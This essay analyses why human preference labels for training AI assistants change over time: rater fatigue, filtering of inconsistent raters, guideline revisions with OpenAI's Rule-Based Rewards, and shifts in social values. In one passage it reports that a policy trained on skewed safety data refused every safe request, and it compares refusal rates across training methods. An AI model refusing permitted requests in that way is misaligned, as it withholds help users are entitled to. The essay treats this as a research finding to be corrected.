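$$\text{MS}=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}}$$

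where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agreed and $p_{\text{exp}}$ how often they would agree by chance. If they agreed 80% of the time and chance agreement was 50%, model stability would be 0.6.

Model stability declined as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but random inconsistency at a constant rate would have produced none. Participants' responses were also less stable on comparisons they found difficult, and the researchers concluded that the instability was more than random noise. The link with difficulty is weak support for this, because random noise under the Bradley-Terry model also makes responses less stable when the choice is close. A rater who chooses one option 88% of the time gives the same answer twice 79% of the time, while one who chooses it 55% of the time does so only about half the time.

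Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median of each measure. Those with stable responses relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, whether their fitted models were stable (147 people) or not (49 people). The researchers measured this change with the entropy of the feature weights, $-\sum_k s_k\ln s_k$, where $s_k$ is feature $k$'s share of the total importance. Entropy is 2.08 if all eight features count equally and 0 if only one matters.

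Another 55 people gave unstable responses, but the models fitted to their choices were stable. They kept using many features, and their overall approach barely changed. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures, and the weight they gave each feature changed a lot between sessions. They also answered faster than the 55, which suggests they deliberated less. Some of the change in their weights could be an artifact, since a model fitted to 60 noisy choices gives noisy weights.

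Bradley-Terry models trained on each person's own choices had prediction error rates 16 points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For the unstable group, error rates also grew with the time since training in three of four tests. Constant noise would have raised the error rate without making it grow, so either these people's preferences were changing or their answers were getting noisier.

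The study explains the simplification less well. A tired participant might look only at the most important feature to save effort. A participant who had thought about the problem for several sessions might conclude that only a few features should matter. Keswani and colleagues point out that both would make the same choices, so a developer would need to know people's reasons to tell the two explanations apart. Checking whether participants still use the simpler rule after a long rest would also help.

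### Greetings rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that some ratings express any preference. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

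The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four categories:

- They classified 25 cases as *non-attitudes*, in which the rater had no real preference and answered because the task required it. The greeting is one example.
- In 14 cases of *constructed preference*, the rater seemed to form a view on the spot. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
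- Four cases were *measurement artifacts*, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt.
- They judged one case to be a *genuine but unsettled* preference, about a model agreeing with a political statement.

These categories depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They treated greetings as content about which nobody could plausibly have a preference, which helps explain why they classified every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude. The 57% share of non-attitudes covers only cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

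Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent raters affected PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the raters with the highest "inconsistency ratio" reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it. If the ratio measures unreliability, unreliable raters are making the dataset too permissive.

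### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

The inconsistency ratio is the variance of a rater's scores across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance in random groups of the same rater's scores. It doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. A rater who scores prompts about animal cruelty from 20 to 100 according to severity will tend to have a higher ratio than one who scores them all between 90 and 100, even if the first would give exactly the same scores next month.

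The ratio can therefore partly measure strictness, which would help explain its strong negative correlation (−0.65) with average harm ratings. Removing raters with high ratios may have removed people who distinguish mild cases from severe ones. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, gives another reason for caution. It found that harm judgments depend on the raters' perspectives as well as on the prompts, and that models adapted to individual raters predicted their judgments better than models of the consensus.

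Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't exclude a particular demographic group. It can still exclude a point of view. They say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves reward models.

Even a filter based on true repeats can remove legitimate uncertainty. Suppose 40 of 100 raters firmly prefer one answer, 20 firmly prefer the other, and 40 are torn and choose at random. The first answer wins 60% of the time. If the developer removes the torn raters, it wins 67% of the time, and its lead in the reward model grows from 0.41 points to 0.69, which overstates the population's preference.

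A safer filter would use only calibration items, because careful raters can also change their minds about a close pair. The developer can then compare the excluded raters with the others on pairs that are a matter of taste. The filter has probably removed noise if the excluded raters' choices are merely closer to an even split, but it has removed a difference of opinion if they consistently prefer the opposite response.

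### Matching the remedy to the process

Shorter sessions address fatigue. The CIFAR-10H worker who deteriorated after 120 images would have done well in a session of 100. But if sessions are too short, a rater who needs time to warm up would spend a larger share of each one doing so. The developer should also show pairs in a different random order to each rater, so that the same pairs don't always come last. None of these studies tested shorter sessions experimentally, although the radiologists' partial recovery after a break suggests that rest helps.

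A developer can address learning by having new raters practice on calibration items until their accuracy levels off, and leaving the practice labels out of the training data. Spreading more calibration items through later sessions would reveal fatigue. Calibration items don't detect recalibration, because a rater whose tastes have changed can still spot obvious mistakes.

Developers can detect recalibration by showing raters some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. By their estimate, 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Twenty repeats are enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank raters, because the margin of error is about 18 percentage points for a rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time. To measure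 drift, the developer should combine the repeats from many raters.

A developer can also model a rater's reliability separately from their preferences:

$$P_{i,t}(y\succ y'\mid x)=(1-\varepsilon_{i,t})\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the share of pairs on which rater $i$ guesses at time $t$. In the earlier example, a model with $\varepsilon=0.4$ would recover the true 80% preference from the observed 68%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest the simpler method of multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score. This reduces an inattentive rater's influence but doesn't correct the labels, so they still move the model's estimate toward 68%, only less strongly.

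Repeated items alone aren't enough to estimate $\varepsilon$. A rater with a true 68% preference who never guesses would repeat a choice 56% of the time, and so would a rater with an 80% preference who guesses on 40% of pairs. Calibration items distinguish the two raters, because the guesser would get about 20% of the obvious pairs wrong.

Mou and colleagues show that tracking a rater's reliability over time can improve accuracy. Their system either labels an image itself or passes it to a human whose accuracy changes during the session. In a test with a simulated human, based on the worker whose labeling got worse after 120 images, accounting for time raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to about 93.8%. The method learns from whether the human's past answers were correct, so it would need calibration items for preference data.

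### When the later judgment deserves more weight

A later judgment deserves more weight if the rater has become more accurate. Suppose a rater gets 70% of calibration items right in the first week and 90% in the fourth, and gives conflicting labels to a pair that has a correct answer. If the errors are independent, the probability that the later label is correct is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}=79\%$$

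If fatigue reverses the two accuracies, the earlier label has the same 79% probability of being correct. When the inconsistency is random, there is no reason to prefer either label. The developer should keep both and train the reward model on the split vote, which correctly represents the pair as close for that rater.

Recalibration is harder to judge because matters of taste have no correct answers to check against. The developer can show a rested rater their earlier and later judgments and ask which one they stand by and why. If the rater says they missed a factual error or a vague passage the first time, that is a good reason to prefer the later judgment.

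If a rater has simply grown tired of a common phrase after reading it in thousands of answers, their later judgment may be sincere but unrepresentative of users. Someone who uses the assistant twice a week might not mind the phrase, and the rater's first impression would predict that person's reaction better.

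## Revised labeling guidelines

Raters can also reverse a judgment because the developer has rewritten their instructions, even though their values stay the same. A rater who likes long answers will choose the shorter of two answers if the guidelines require penalizing padding, and may go back to choosing the longer one if a later version drops that rule.

A change in guidelines is usually easier to detect than the other causes. Tastes tend to change over months, but new guidelines take effect on a known date and apply to every rater who receives them, whatever their age or tenure. Labels change only for pairs where the old and new guidelines call for different labels.

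### How one rewritten rule changes the labels

Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer a refusal whenever a request involves hateful text. The developer then learns that content moderators want help sorting hateful posts from harmless ones. Under the new rule, the model should refuse to write hateful text but help classify it. Each round of labeling contains 1,000 pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies.

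| Request | Pairs per round | Refusal wins, old rule | Refusal wins, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write hateful text | 300 | 95% | 95% |
| Classify hateful text | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Ordinary question | 600 | 5% | 5% |
| All requests | 1,000 | 40.5% | 32.5% |

The labels have reversed for one class of pairs and stayed the same for the others. An analyst who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that raters had become slightly more tolerant of risky answers in general.

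If a developer pools equal numbers of old and new labels, the refusal wins half the comparisons on classification requests, and the reward model gives both answers the same score. With three old rounds and one new one, the refusal wins 70% of these comparisons and scores 0.85 points higher, so the policy keeps learning the abandoned rule. The developer should relabel or retire the 100 classification pairs in each old round, but the other 900 are still valid.

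Some revisions affect cases that their writers never considered. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents a version of OpenAI's public rules for model behavior that the company intended to cover every reason for refusing a request. Raters working from such a list should mark down any refusal whose reason isn't on it.

When a revision deletes a rule instead of reversing it, raters fall back on their own taste. If the old guidelines required bullet points and the new ones don't mention formatting, the bulleted answer's win rate might drop from 90% to 60% at one vendor and to 30% at another. The labels then depend more on who the raters are, so later rater turnover changes them more.

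### Revisions that developers have documented

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. These instructions conflict only when the more helpful answer is less truthful or more harmful. For example, one answer might be thorough but include an invented statistic, while the other is thin but accurate. A reward model that had learned the training labels perfectly would still get some of these pairs wrong if the developer tested it on labels from the final evaluations.

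Meta revised its guidelines only after version 12 of its character model overused emojis. Emoji use had already jumped in version 11, but that version increased the depth of user engagement by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues changed the mix of training data at the same time as the guidelines, so it's unclear how much the new guidelines contributed to the later fall in emoji use. Emojis were still more than three times as common in version 15 as in version 1.

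The team asked raters throughout whether a response was a false refusal and whether it repeated a stock phrase or pattern. Answers to such questions are easier to compare across revisions. Nie and colleagues also credit their otherwise stable guidelines for keeping the reward model from getting worse on old batches as they added new ones. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group with frequent revisions.

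On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that it made this change because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. The update also drops most of the style rules. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

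A new version of the Spec doesn't show that raters received new instructions. OpenAI intended the first version as guidelines for researchers and data labelers, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, and took parts of it from documents it had already used for RLHF. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it leaves out details of training. The company usually writes the Spec to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind. Raters might have received matching instructions before October 29, after it or not at all. An analyst would still need the raters' own guidelines to explain a sudden change in OpenAI's labels around that date.

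### Criteria that depend on the outputs

Meta's developers had little reason to write a rule about excessive emojis until a model overused them. More generally, people often work out what they want from an answer by reading answers.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners who used EvalGen, a tool for evaluating a language model's outputs, on a task adapted from real use. In EvalGen, a second model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but grading changed their criteria. Even those who began by grading kept refining their criteria afterward, and some went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs.

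Nine people are a small sample, and they were writing criteria for themselves, whereas paid raters usually apply someone else's. In preference collection, criteria drift should therefore mainly affect the staff who write the guidelines, and reach raters through revised guidelines. It could also affect raters directly where the guidelines leave room for interpretation. Their labels would then change even if the guidelines stayed the same, which is a form of within-rater drift.

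Because of criteria drift, guidelines and answers don't change independently. One round's answers influence the next round's guidelines, which often arrive together with a new policy model. A sudden change in the labels could then come from the new guidelines or the new model's answers. To separate the two effects, some raters would have to judge the old answers under the new guidelines and the new answers under the old ones.

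Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) later examined whether such revisions are always improvements. For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, they recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had previously used dietary advice or tutoring. Participants wrote criteria for chatbot answers after reading only the prompt, then revised or added to them after reading three answers. Some additions corrected real faults. For example, one dietitian added a rule excluding the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing an answer that recommended both for weight loss.

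Other additions seem to have come from whatever the answers happened to contain. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterward, they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding. Experts, lay users and five language models given the same task all moved toward features present in the answers, such as clear structure and an encouraging tone.

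Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether people were discovering what they wanted or overfitting to the examples. They suggest that people who see the same evidence tend to revise their beliefs in the same direction. They worry about this more with experts, whose initial criteria came from professional knowledge, than with lay users, who may need to see an answer to know what they need from it.

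The study can't settle the question, because every participant in a field saw the same answers and no comparison group wrote a second list without seeing any. The dietitians might have thought of formatting anyway, given more time on the task. A better test would show the new criteria to people who hadn't seen those answers. If they accept a criterion as soon as they read it, it was probably missing from the first list. If only people who saw bulleted answers insist on bullet points, the answers probably created the demand.

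The developer's response depends on which explanation is right. If people had overlooked the criterion, the developer has reason to relabel the old pairs whose labels it would change. If the criterion reflects the quirks of a single policy, it may not suit the next policy's answers, so the developer has less reason to change the old labels.

### Rule-Based Rewards

Relabeling after every revision is slow and expensive. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI put safety rules directly into the reward instead of first turning them into human preference labels. They had seen raters fill gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. For example, when ranking responses to people at risk of self-harm, some raters favored responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

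The method breaks the guidelines into propositions, statements about an answer that are either true or false. Examples are "contains a short apology", "refuses the request" and "uses judgmental language". Rules then rank combinations of propositions for each type of request. If the model should refuse outright, a refusal without judgmental language is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and an answer that complies is unacceptable. Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

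$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{rm}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities and $w_i$ is its weight. Some of the $\phi_i$ are calculated from several propositions and give the probability of a whole class, such as "ideal".

To fit the weights, the researchers had a language model write four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, the loss is

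$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_l)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_w)\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

For this method, researchers labeled 518 model answers by hand, marking which propositions were true of each, and used the labels to tune the grader's prompts. Of the answers, 268 were to requests the model should fulfill, 132 to requests it should firmly refuse, and 118 to requests it should refuse more gently, as in conversations about self-harm. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, but the smallest only 43.8%, so the method depends on a capable grader.

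In the example about hateful text, suppose the helpfulness model gives a refusal 0.2 points and a correct classification 1.0. The grader is 95% sure that the first refuses and the second complies, and assigns 5% to the opposite in each case. If the old rule gives refusing a weight of 2 and complying a weight of −2, the totals are

$$0.2+2(0.95)-2(0.05)=2.0, \qquad 1.0+2(0.05)-2(0.95)=-0.8$$

and the refusal wins. The new rule moves classification requests to the group that the model should help with, where the weights might be −1 for refusing and 1 for complying. The refusal's total becomes −0.7 and the classification's 1.9. The order reverses without any change to the helpfulness labels.

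### What the method achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three models. One was trained with only helpfulness data, another also with human safety labels, and the third with Rule-Based Rewards in place of those labels. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model produced them.

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
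| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives safety and usefulness equal weight. Rule-Based Rewards scored higher than human feedback because the model trained with them refused far fewer safe requests, although it also produced more unsafe content. By one automated measure, 99.8% of answers to 790 unsafe prompts from public conversations were safe after training on human labels, compared with 96.0% with Rule-Based Rewards and 69.3% with helpfulness data alone. A developer who considers an unsafe answer much worse than a needless refusal might still choose human labels.

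The method has a clearer advantage when the rules change:

| Revision | What the developer updates | What the developer can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals should no longer apologize | Ranking rule, ranked examples, weights | Propositions and hand labels |
| Answers should not contain emojis | New proposition, grader prompt, some hand labels, ranked examples, weights | Existing propositions and their labels |
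| The model should classify hateful text | Group to which these requests belong, ranked examples, weights | Propositions and most hand labels |

Grader prompts also describe the policy, so the developer should check them after any revision. The helpfulness labels stay as they are, but the model needs another training run. The model also learns to imitate the synthetic answers rated "ideal", so any that break the new rule need replacing. Each type of request has only about 20 weights and needs roughly 300 prompts, so fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

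Mu and colleagues also added the rule-based term to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. For a medium-sized policy, F1 rose from 87.7 to 94.2. A developer can therefore correct for some outdated labels without finding and removing them, at least for faults that the propositions describe. The method is less suited to tasks such as essay writing, where it's harder to reduce quality to a list of true-or-false statements.

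### From detailed rules to broader values

OpenAI has since developed other uses for written rules. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* that the company might use the Model Spec directly in training. Another method, deliberative alignment, trains models to reason about written safety rules before answering. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing it as helpful but not a complete solution.

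That month the company also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios covering as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models followed the Spec better, but OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by more recent policies, since a model could lose points under these even if it perfectly followed the rules of its time.

Constantin reports that OpenAI was testing new methods to teach models the Spec's values after the October 2026 revision. Values such as care are harder to state as propositions than a ban on judgmental language, so a grader would have more room for interpretation and developers would find its decisions harder to check.

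Language models can also write criteria, but their criteria don't always agree with those of experts. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, one model's criteria required an answer about cereal to explain the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid the term. If a model drafts the propositions, someone who knows the subject should therefore review them before they affect the reward.

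### Version tags and rewards that read the guidelines

A version tag, stored with each label, identifies the exact instructions the rater saw. Dates are a poor substitute when vendors adopt a revision on different days. Small changes need tags too. Mu and colleagues had to keep clarifying what they meant by "diverse" answers while raters were collecting them, and numbering only major revisions would miss these clarifications.

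With tags, a developer can compare two versions of the guidelines, identify the cases they decide differently and review only those labels. A language model could do some of the relabeling, if it proves reliable enough. The developer can also give the guideline version $g$ to the reward model as an input:

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x,g)=\sigma\big(r(x,y,g)-r(x,y',g)\big)$$

In the refusal example, such a model can learn that a refusal scores 2.20 points higher on classification requests under the old rule and 2.20 points lower under the new one. It can still learn from both rounds of labels on the other 900 pairs. The developer supplies the current guideline version when training the policy.

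If $g$ is only a version number, the reward model can't predict judgments under a future version. A model that reads the full text of the guidelines could in principle. But if the dataset contains only two versions, the model may learn to recognize each text without learning how changes in wording affect judgments. To learn this, it needs many rules, or many variations of the same rule.

For Sparrow, a 2022 dialogue model, DeepMind trained a reward model to detect whether an answer might violate a given rule. It collected more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, according to Mu and colleagues. Rule-Based Rewards need much less human data because the grader is a general language model that follows written descriptions and a few examples.

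If new guidelines and a new policy are introduced on the same day, a reward model that takes the guidelines as input may attribute an effect of the new policy's answers to the guidelines. The developer can reduce this risk by having half the raters keep using the old guidelines for a week while all raters judge the same pairs.

### When raters follow new rules imperfectly

New guidelines take effect on a particular day, but raters may need weeks to learn them. In the refusal example, let $q$ be the share of judgments on classification requests in which raters apply the new rule. The refusal then wins with probability

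$$0.9(1-q)+0.1q$$

If $q$ is 60%, the refusal wins 42% of the time and trails by only 0.32 points, compared with 2.20 if every rater followed the new rule. If $q$ rises to 95% over the next five weeks, the win rate falls to 14%, so an abrupt revision looks like gradual within-rater drift. The version tag stays the same throughout because it records the instructions raters received, not the ones they applied.

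A developer can estimate $q$ with test pairs whose correct label differs between the old and new guidelines. Raters who ignored the revision would still pass on pairs whose label is the same under both. Asking raters which rule they used helps identify the remedy. Those who cite the old rule need training, while a new rule that many raters cite but misapply probably needs clearer wording. If raters understand the new rule but reject it, more examples won't help, and the developer has to decide whether their objection is a reason to reconsider the rule.

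Raters can follow their instructions and still produce data that trains a model to behave badly. The raters in Mu and colleagues' study had been labeling similar safety prompts for months. Their instructions called for diverse answers but didn't specify how often a safe request should come with a refusal as a bad example. Only a third of the safe requests included such a refusal. The first policy trained with the data refused every safe request in the test set, even though the safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

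The problem was missing comparisons, so more training in how to rank answers wouldn't have fixed it. For every safe request, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers with a refusal from a list of about 50. They then trained the human-feedback model that scored 91.7.

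## Changes in values and tastes that models did not cause

Labels can also change through exogenous value drift, when the society around the raters changes for reasons unrelated to the models. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) uses the broader term "preference drift", which also covers changes caused by new information or a different group of respondents.

### Values, tastes and facts

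Moral values can change a lot over a few decades. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) reports that 11.8% of Americans in 1973 said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all", compared with 58.3% in 2018. Suppose a man asks how to tell his parents about his boyfriend, and raters choose between an answer that helps him plan the conversation and one that urges him to end the relationship. Many raters who would have chosen the second answer in 1973 would choose the first today.

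Language norms change too. In 1999, the word "bugger" in a truck advertisement caused national outrage in New Zealand. It has long since ceased to rank among the most offensive words, according to the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted*. A rater who once rejected an answer for containing "bugger" might now find the word friendly.

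A change in the facts can reverse a label without any change in preference. *Still Fresh?* (2026), which compares technical documentation from October 2024 and October 2025, notes that the way to code the same task can vary between software versions. A rater who wants working code may therefore choose one answer in 2024 and the other in 2025.

A rater's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ at time $t$ can be written as $r_t(x,y,s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at that time. New values or tastes change the function $r_t$, while a software update changes only $s_t$. If the dataset doesn't record $s_t$, both changes look like concept shift.

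A developer can often tell a change in values from a change in facts by asking raters to assume the old facts. If raters were told that the user still had the 2024 version of a program installed, they would go back to the 2024 answer. Asking raters to imagine it is 1973 might help them guess what people thought then, but it wouldn't make them agree. Some cases are mixed, as when new medical evidence changes someone's view of drug laws.

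A label's age is a poor guide to whether the facts behind it are still true. A software update can make last week's label wrong, while a ten-year-old label about arithmetic is still right. The developer should look for the pairs that depend on the changed fact and leave the others alone.

### Changing minds and changing generations

Public opinion can move because people change their minds or because younger generations replace older ones. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, showed how to separate the two using repeated surveys. Kranjac and Wagmiller use a linear version of the method, which predicts answers from the survey year and the respondent's year of birth:

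$$\text{change}\approx b_{\text{year}}\,(t_2-t_1)+b_{\text{birth}}\,(\bar c_2-\bar c_1)$$

Here $b_{\text{year}}$ is the yearly change among people born in the same year, $b_{\text{birth}}$ is the difference between people born one year apart, and $\bar c_1$ and $\bar c_2$ are the average birth years of the respondents in the two surveys. The first term estimates how much people changed their minds, and the second estimates how much generational replacement contributed. The method can't fully separate either from the effects of aging.

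Acceptance of same-sex relations barely changed between 1973 and 1991. Generational replacement raised it by 4.8 percentage points, but people changing their minds lowered it by 4.6 points. Between 2002 and 2018, both raised acceptance, replacement by 8.2 points and changes of mind by 21.0.

Such rapid changes of mind are unusual. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* found that demographic change mattered more than changes of mind on six of eight questions about American opinion, and that its effect was about twice as large on average. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. By 2019, only a quarter did, although views within each generation had barely changed.

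In *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018*, Hout (2020) compared 276 measures from this long-running survey of American adults. For 69% of them, differences between generations were larger than differences between survey years. Support for legalizing marijuana was an exception, rising from 36% in 2006 to 65% in 2018 mainly because people of all ages became more favorable.

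Hout attributes the growing acceptance of same-sex relations mainly to generational replacement, whereas Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 58% of the rise since 1973 to changes within generations. They measured different things. Hout measured how well birth year and survey year each help to predict individual answers, and birth year can predict them well even if replacement has been slow. Kranjac and Wagmiller's measure is more useful to a developer who wants to know why opinion changed between two dates.

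Surveys that return to the same people can show whether individual changes last. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analyzed 183 GSS questions that three panels of Americans answered three times, about two years apart. They compared two models:

$$\text{settled: } y_{it}=\alpha_t+U_i+\epsilon_{it},\qquad \text{updating: } y_{it}=\alpha_t+\rho\,y_{i,t-1}+\epsilon_{it}$$

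In the settled model, person $i$ has a fixed disposition $U_i$, and any departure from it is temporary. In the updating model, a fraction $\rho$ of any change carries over into the next answer. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and the spread of answers stays constant, the correlation between answers is 0.8 for consecutive surveys but only 0.64 for the first and third. The settled model predicts the same correlation for every pair of surveys, provided the temporary departures are equally large each time.

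The settled model fit better in 71% of 536 combinations of question and panel, and versions of the updating model fit better in 16%. The rest were inconclusive. A model in which the population's average didn't change over the four years fit acceptably in 83% of cases. So someone who changes a survey answer will probably not stick with the new one.

Four years may be too short to see some changes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes change after major life transitions. These changes needn't affect overall public opinion, since some people become parents every year, but they could affect a small team of raters who stay for a long time.

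### Judgments of offensive language

Views on offensive words can reverse direction within a decade. The Broadcasting Standards Authority's *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025) surveyed 1,501 New Zealanders about 31 words, 26 of which were also in the 2021 survey. The share of people who found a word totally unacceptable in broadcasting rose significantly for 15 of the 26 and fell significantly for one. The average change, up or down, was 4.6 percentage points, and the largest was 9.

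The two words with the largest increases were misogynistic, and the Broadcasting Standards Authority suggests that heated public debate, including in parliament, may have made people more aware of how offensive these words are. The share who found one religious profanity totally unacceptable fell from 64% in 2013 to 46% in 2021. It would have reached 37% in 2025 if it had kept falling at the same rate, but it rose to 53%.

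Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, surveyed 4,289 adults for *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) and found attitudes broadly consistent with those in 2021. Participants felt that society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language, but this was an impression, not a measured trend. If they are right, a single toxicity score could stay constant while people judged swearing less harshly and discriminatory language more harshly.

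Both surveys are about broadcasting, and people may have different standards for a chatbot. A more direct test would have new raters judge an old toxicity dataset under its original guidelines.

### Years of opinion change, months of data

The next table shows how large some of these changes would be over the 14 weeks that Meta spent collecting preferences for Llama 2, and over three years, for a longer dataset, assuming that opinion moved at a steady rate.

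| Opinion | Points per year | Over 14 weeks | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US support for legal marijuana, 2006–2018 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| US acceptance of same-sex relations, 1990–2018 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Average offensive word in New Zealand, 2021–2025 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| US support for banning communist books, from 1972 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Even the fastest of these changes would be hard to detect in 14 weeks. A 0.6-point difference between two rounds would reach twice its standard error only if each round had about 50,000 independent labels on that topic. Replacing a team of 20 raters with another from the same population could easily produce a difference ten times as large.

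Most preference pairs also have little to do with contested values. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the chosen and rejected answers in two widely used datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, usually differed very little in the stances they expressed. If 5% of pairs depend on an issue and opinion on it moves by 2.4 points, the overall win rate changes by only 0.12 points.

Exogenous drift is therefore unlikely to explain a large shift between labeling rounds a few months apart. It is more plausible when a developer reuses labels for several years, or when the shift is limited to a topic on which surveys show a similar change.

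### Experiments with simulated drift

There is very little direct evidence of exogenous drift in AI preference datasets, and the best-known experiments simulate it. Son and colleagues tested a training method that gives recent labels more weight, and they created the drift themselves in three ways:

- They took survey answers from different countries and shifted them over 100 time steps from American opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil.
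- They assigned random dates to UltraFeedback pairs, then used one reward model to label the pairs before a chosen date and another to label those after it.
- They did the same with part of HH-RLHF, replacing a score for helpfulness with one for safety, either suddenly or gradually.

The country experiment is closer to rater turnover than to people changing their minds. The other two are more like guideline revisions, since they replace one standard with another.

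The simulated changes were also very large. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the two reward models disagreed on between 50% and 100% of the pairs. Son and colleagues' method did better than ordinary training only when the models disagreed on more than 70% of pairs, and about as well otherwise. By comparison, support for legal marijuana moved by 29 points in 12 years, one of the fastest changes in the GSS. The experiments show that recency weighting can handle a drastic reversal, but not that real drift is large enough to need it.

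### Whose preferences should count

If preferences have changed, the developer has to decide which ones to follow. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither, or an average. A developer who pools all the rounds in effect chooses the average, even without intending to.

Son and colleagues give priority to current preferences. One can defend this out of respect for the people who use the assistant and have to live with its answers. They can explain their present views and object if the assistant ignores them, and many regard their old views as mistakes. When views have changed because one generation replaced another, many of those who held the earlier view are no longer alive. An assistant that followed the majority opinion of 1973 on same-sex relations would serve almost nobody's considered wishes. But a current preference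 may be temporary, and a model trained on it will still be in use months later.

People sometimes have good reason to keep their earlier preferences. A society may adopt protections for free speech or for minorities in calm times because it expects to be tempted to abandon them in a crisis. Following the preferences people have during the crisis would defeat the purpose of those protections. A fixed standard is also harder for a government, a company or an organized campaign to manipulate. But the starting date is arbitrary, and a standard fixed in 1972 would also have preserved that year's prejudices.

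A third option is to update only on changes that people make on reflection and can stand behind. Keswani and colleagues favor distinguishing legitimate changes, such as those that come from more experience and thought, from arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or inattention. This explains why someone might want an assistant to adopt a fairer policy for allocating kidneys but ignore a choice made in a bad mood.

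This option is harder to apply. A preference label doesn't include the rater's reasons, and a developer who judges which reasons are good enough may end up approving only the changes it likes. Generational replacement adds another problem, because it can change overall opinion without anyone reconsidering their views. The developer could instead ask whether members of the new generation still hold their view after hearing the best arguments against it.

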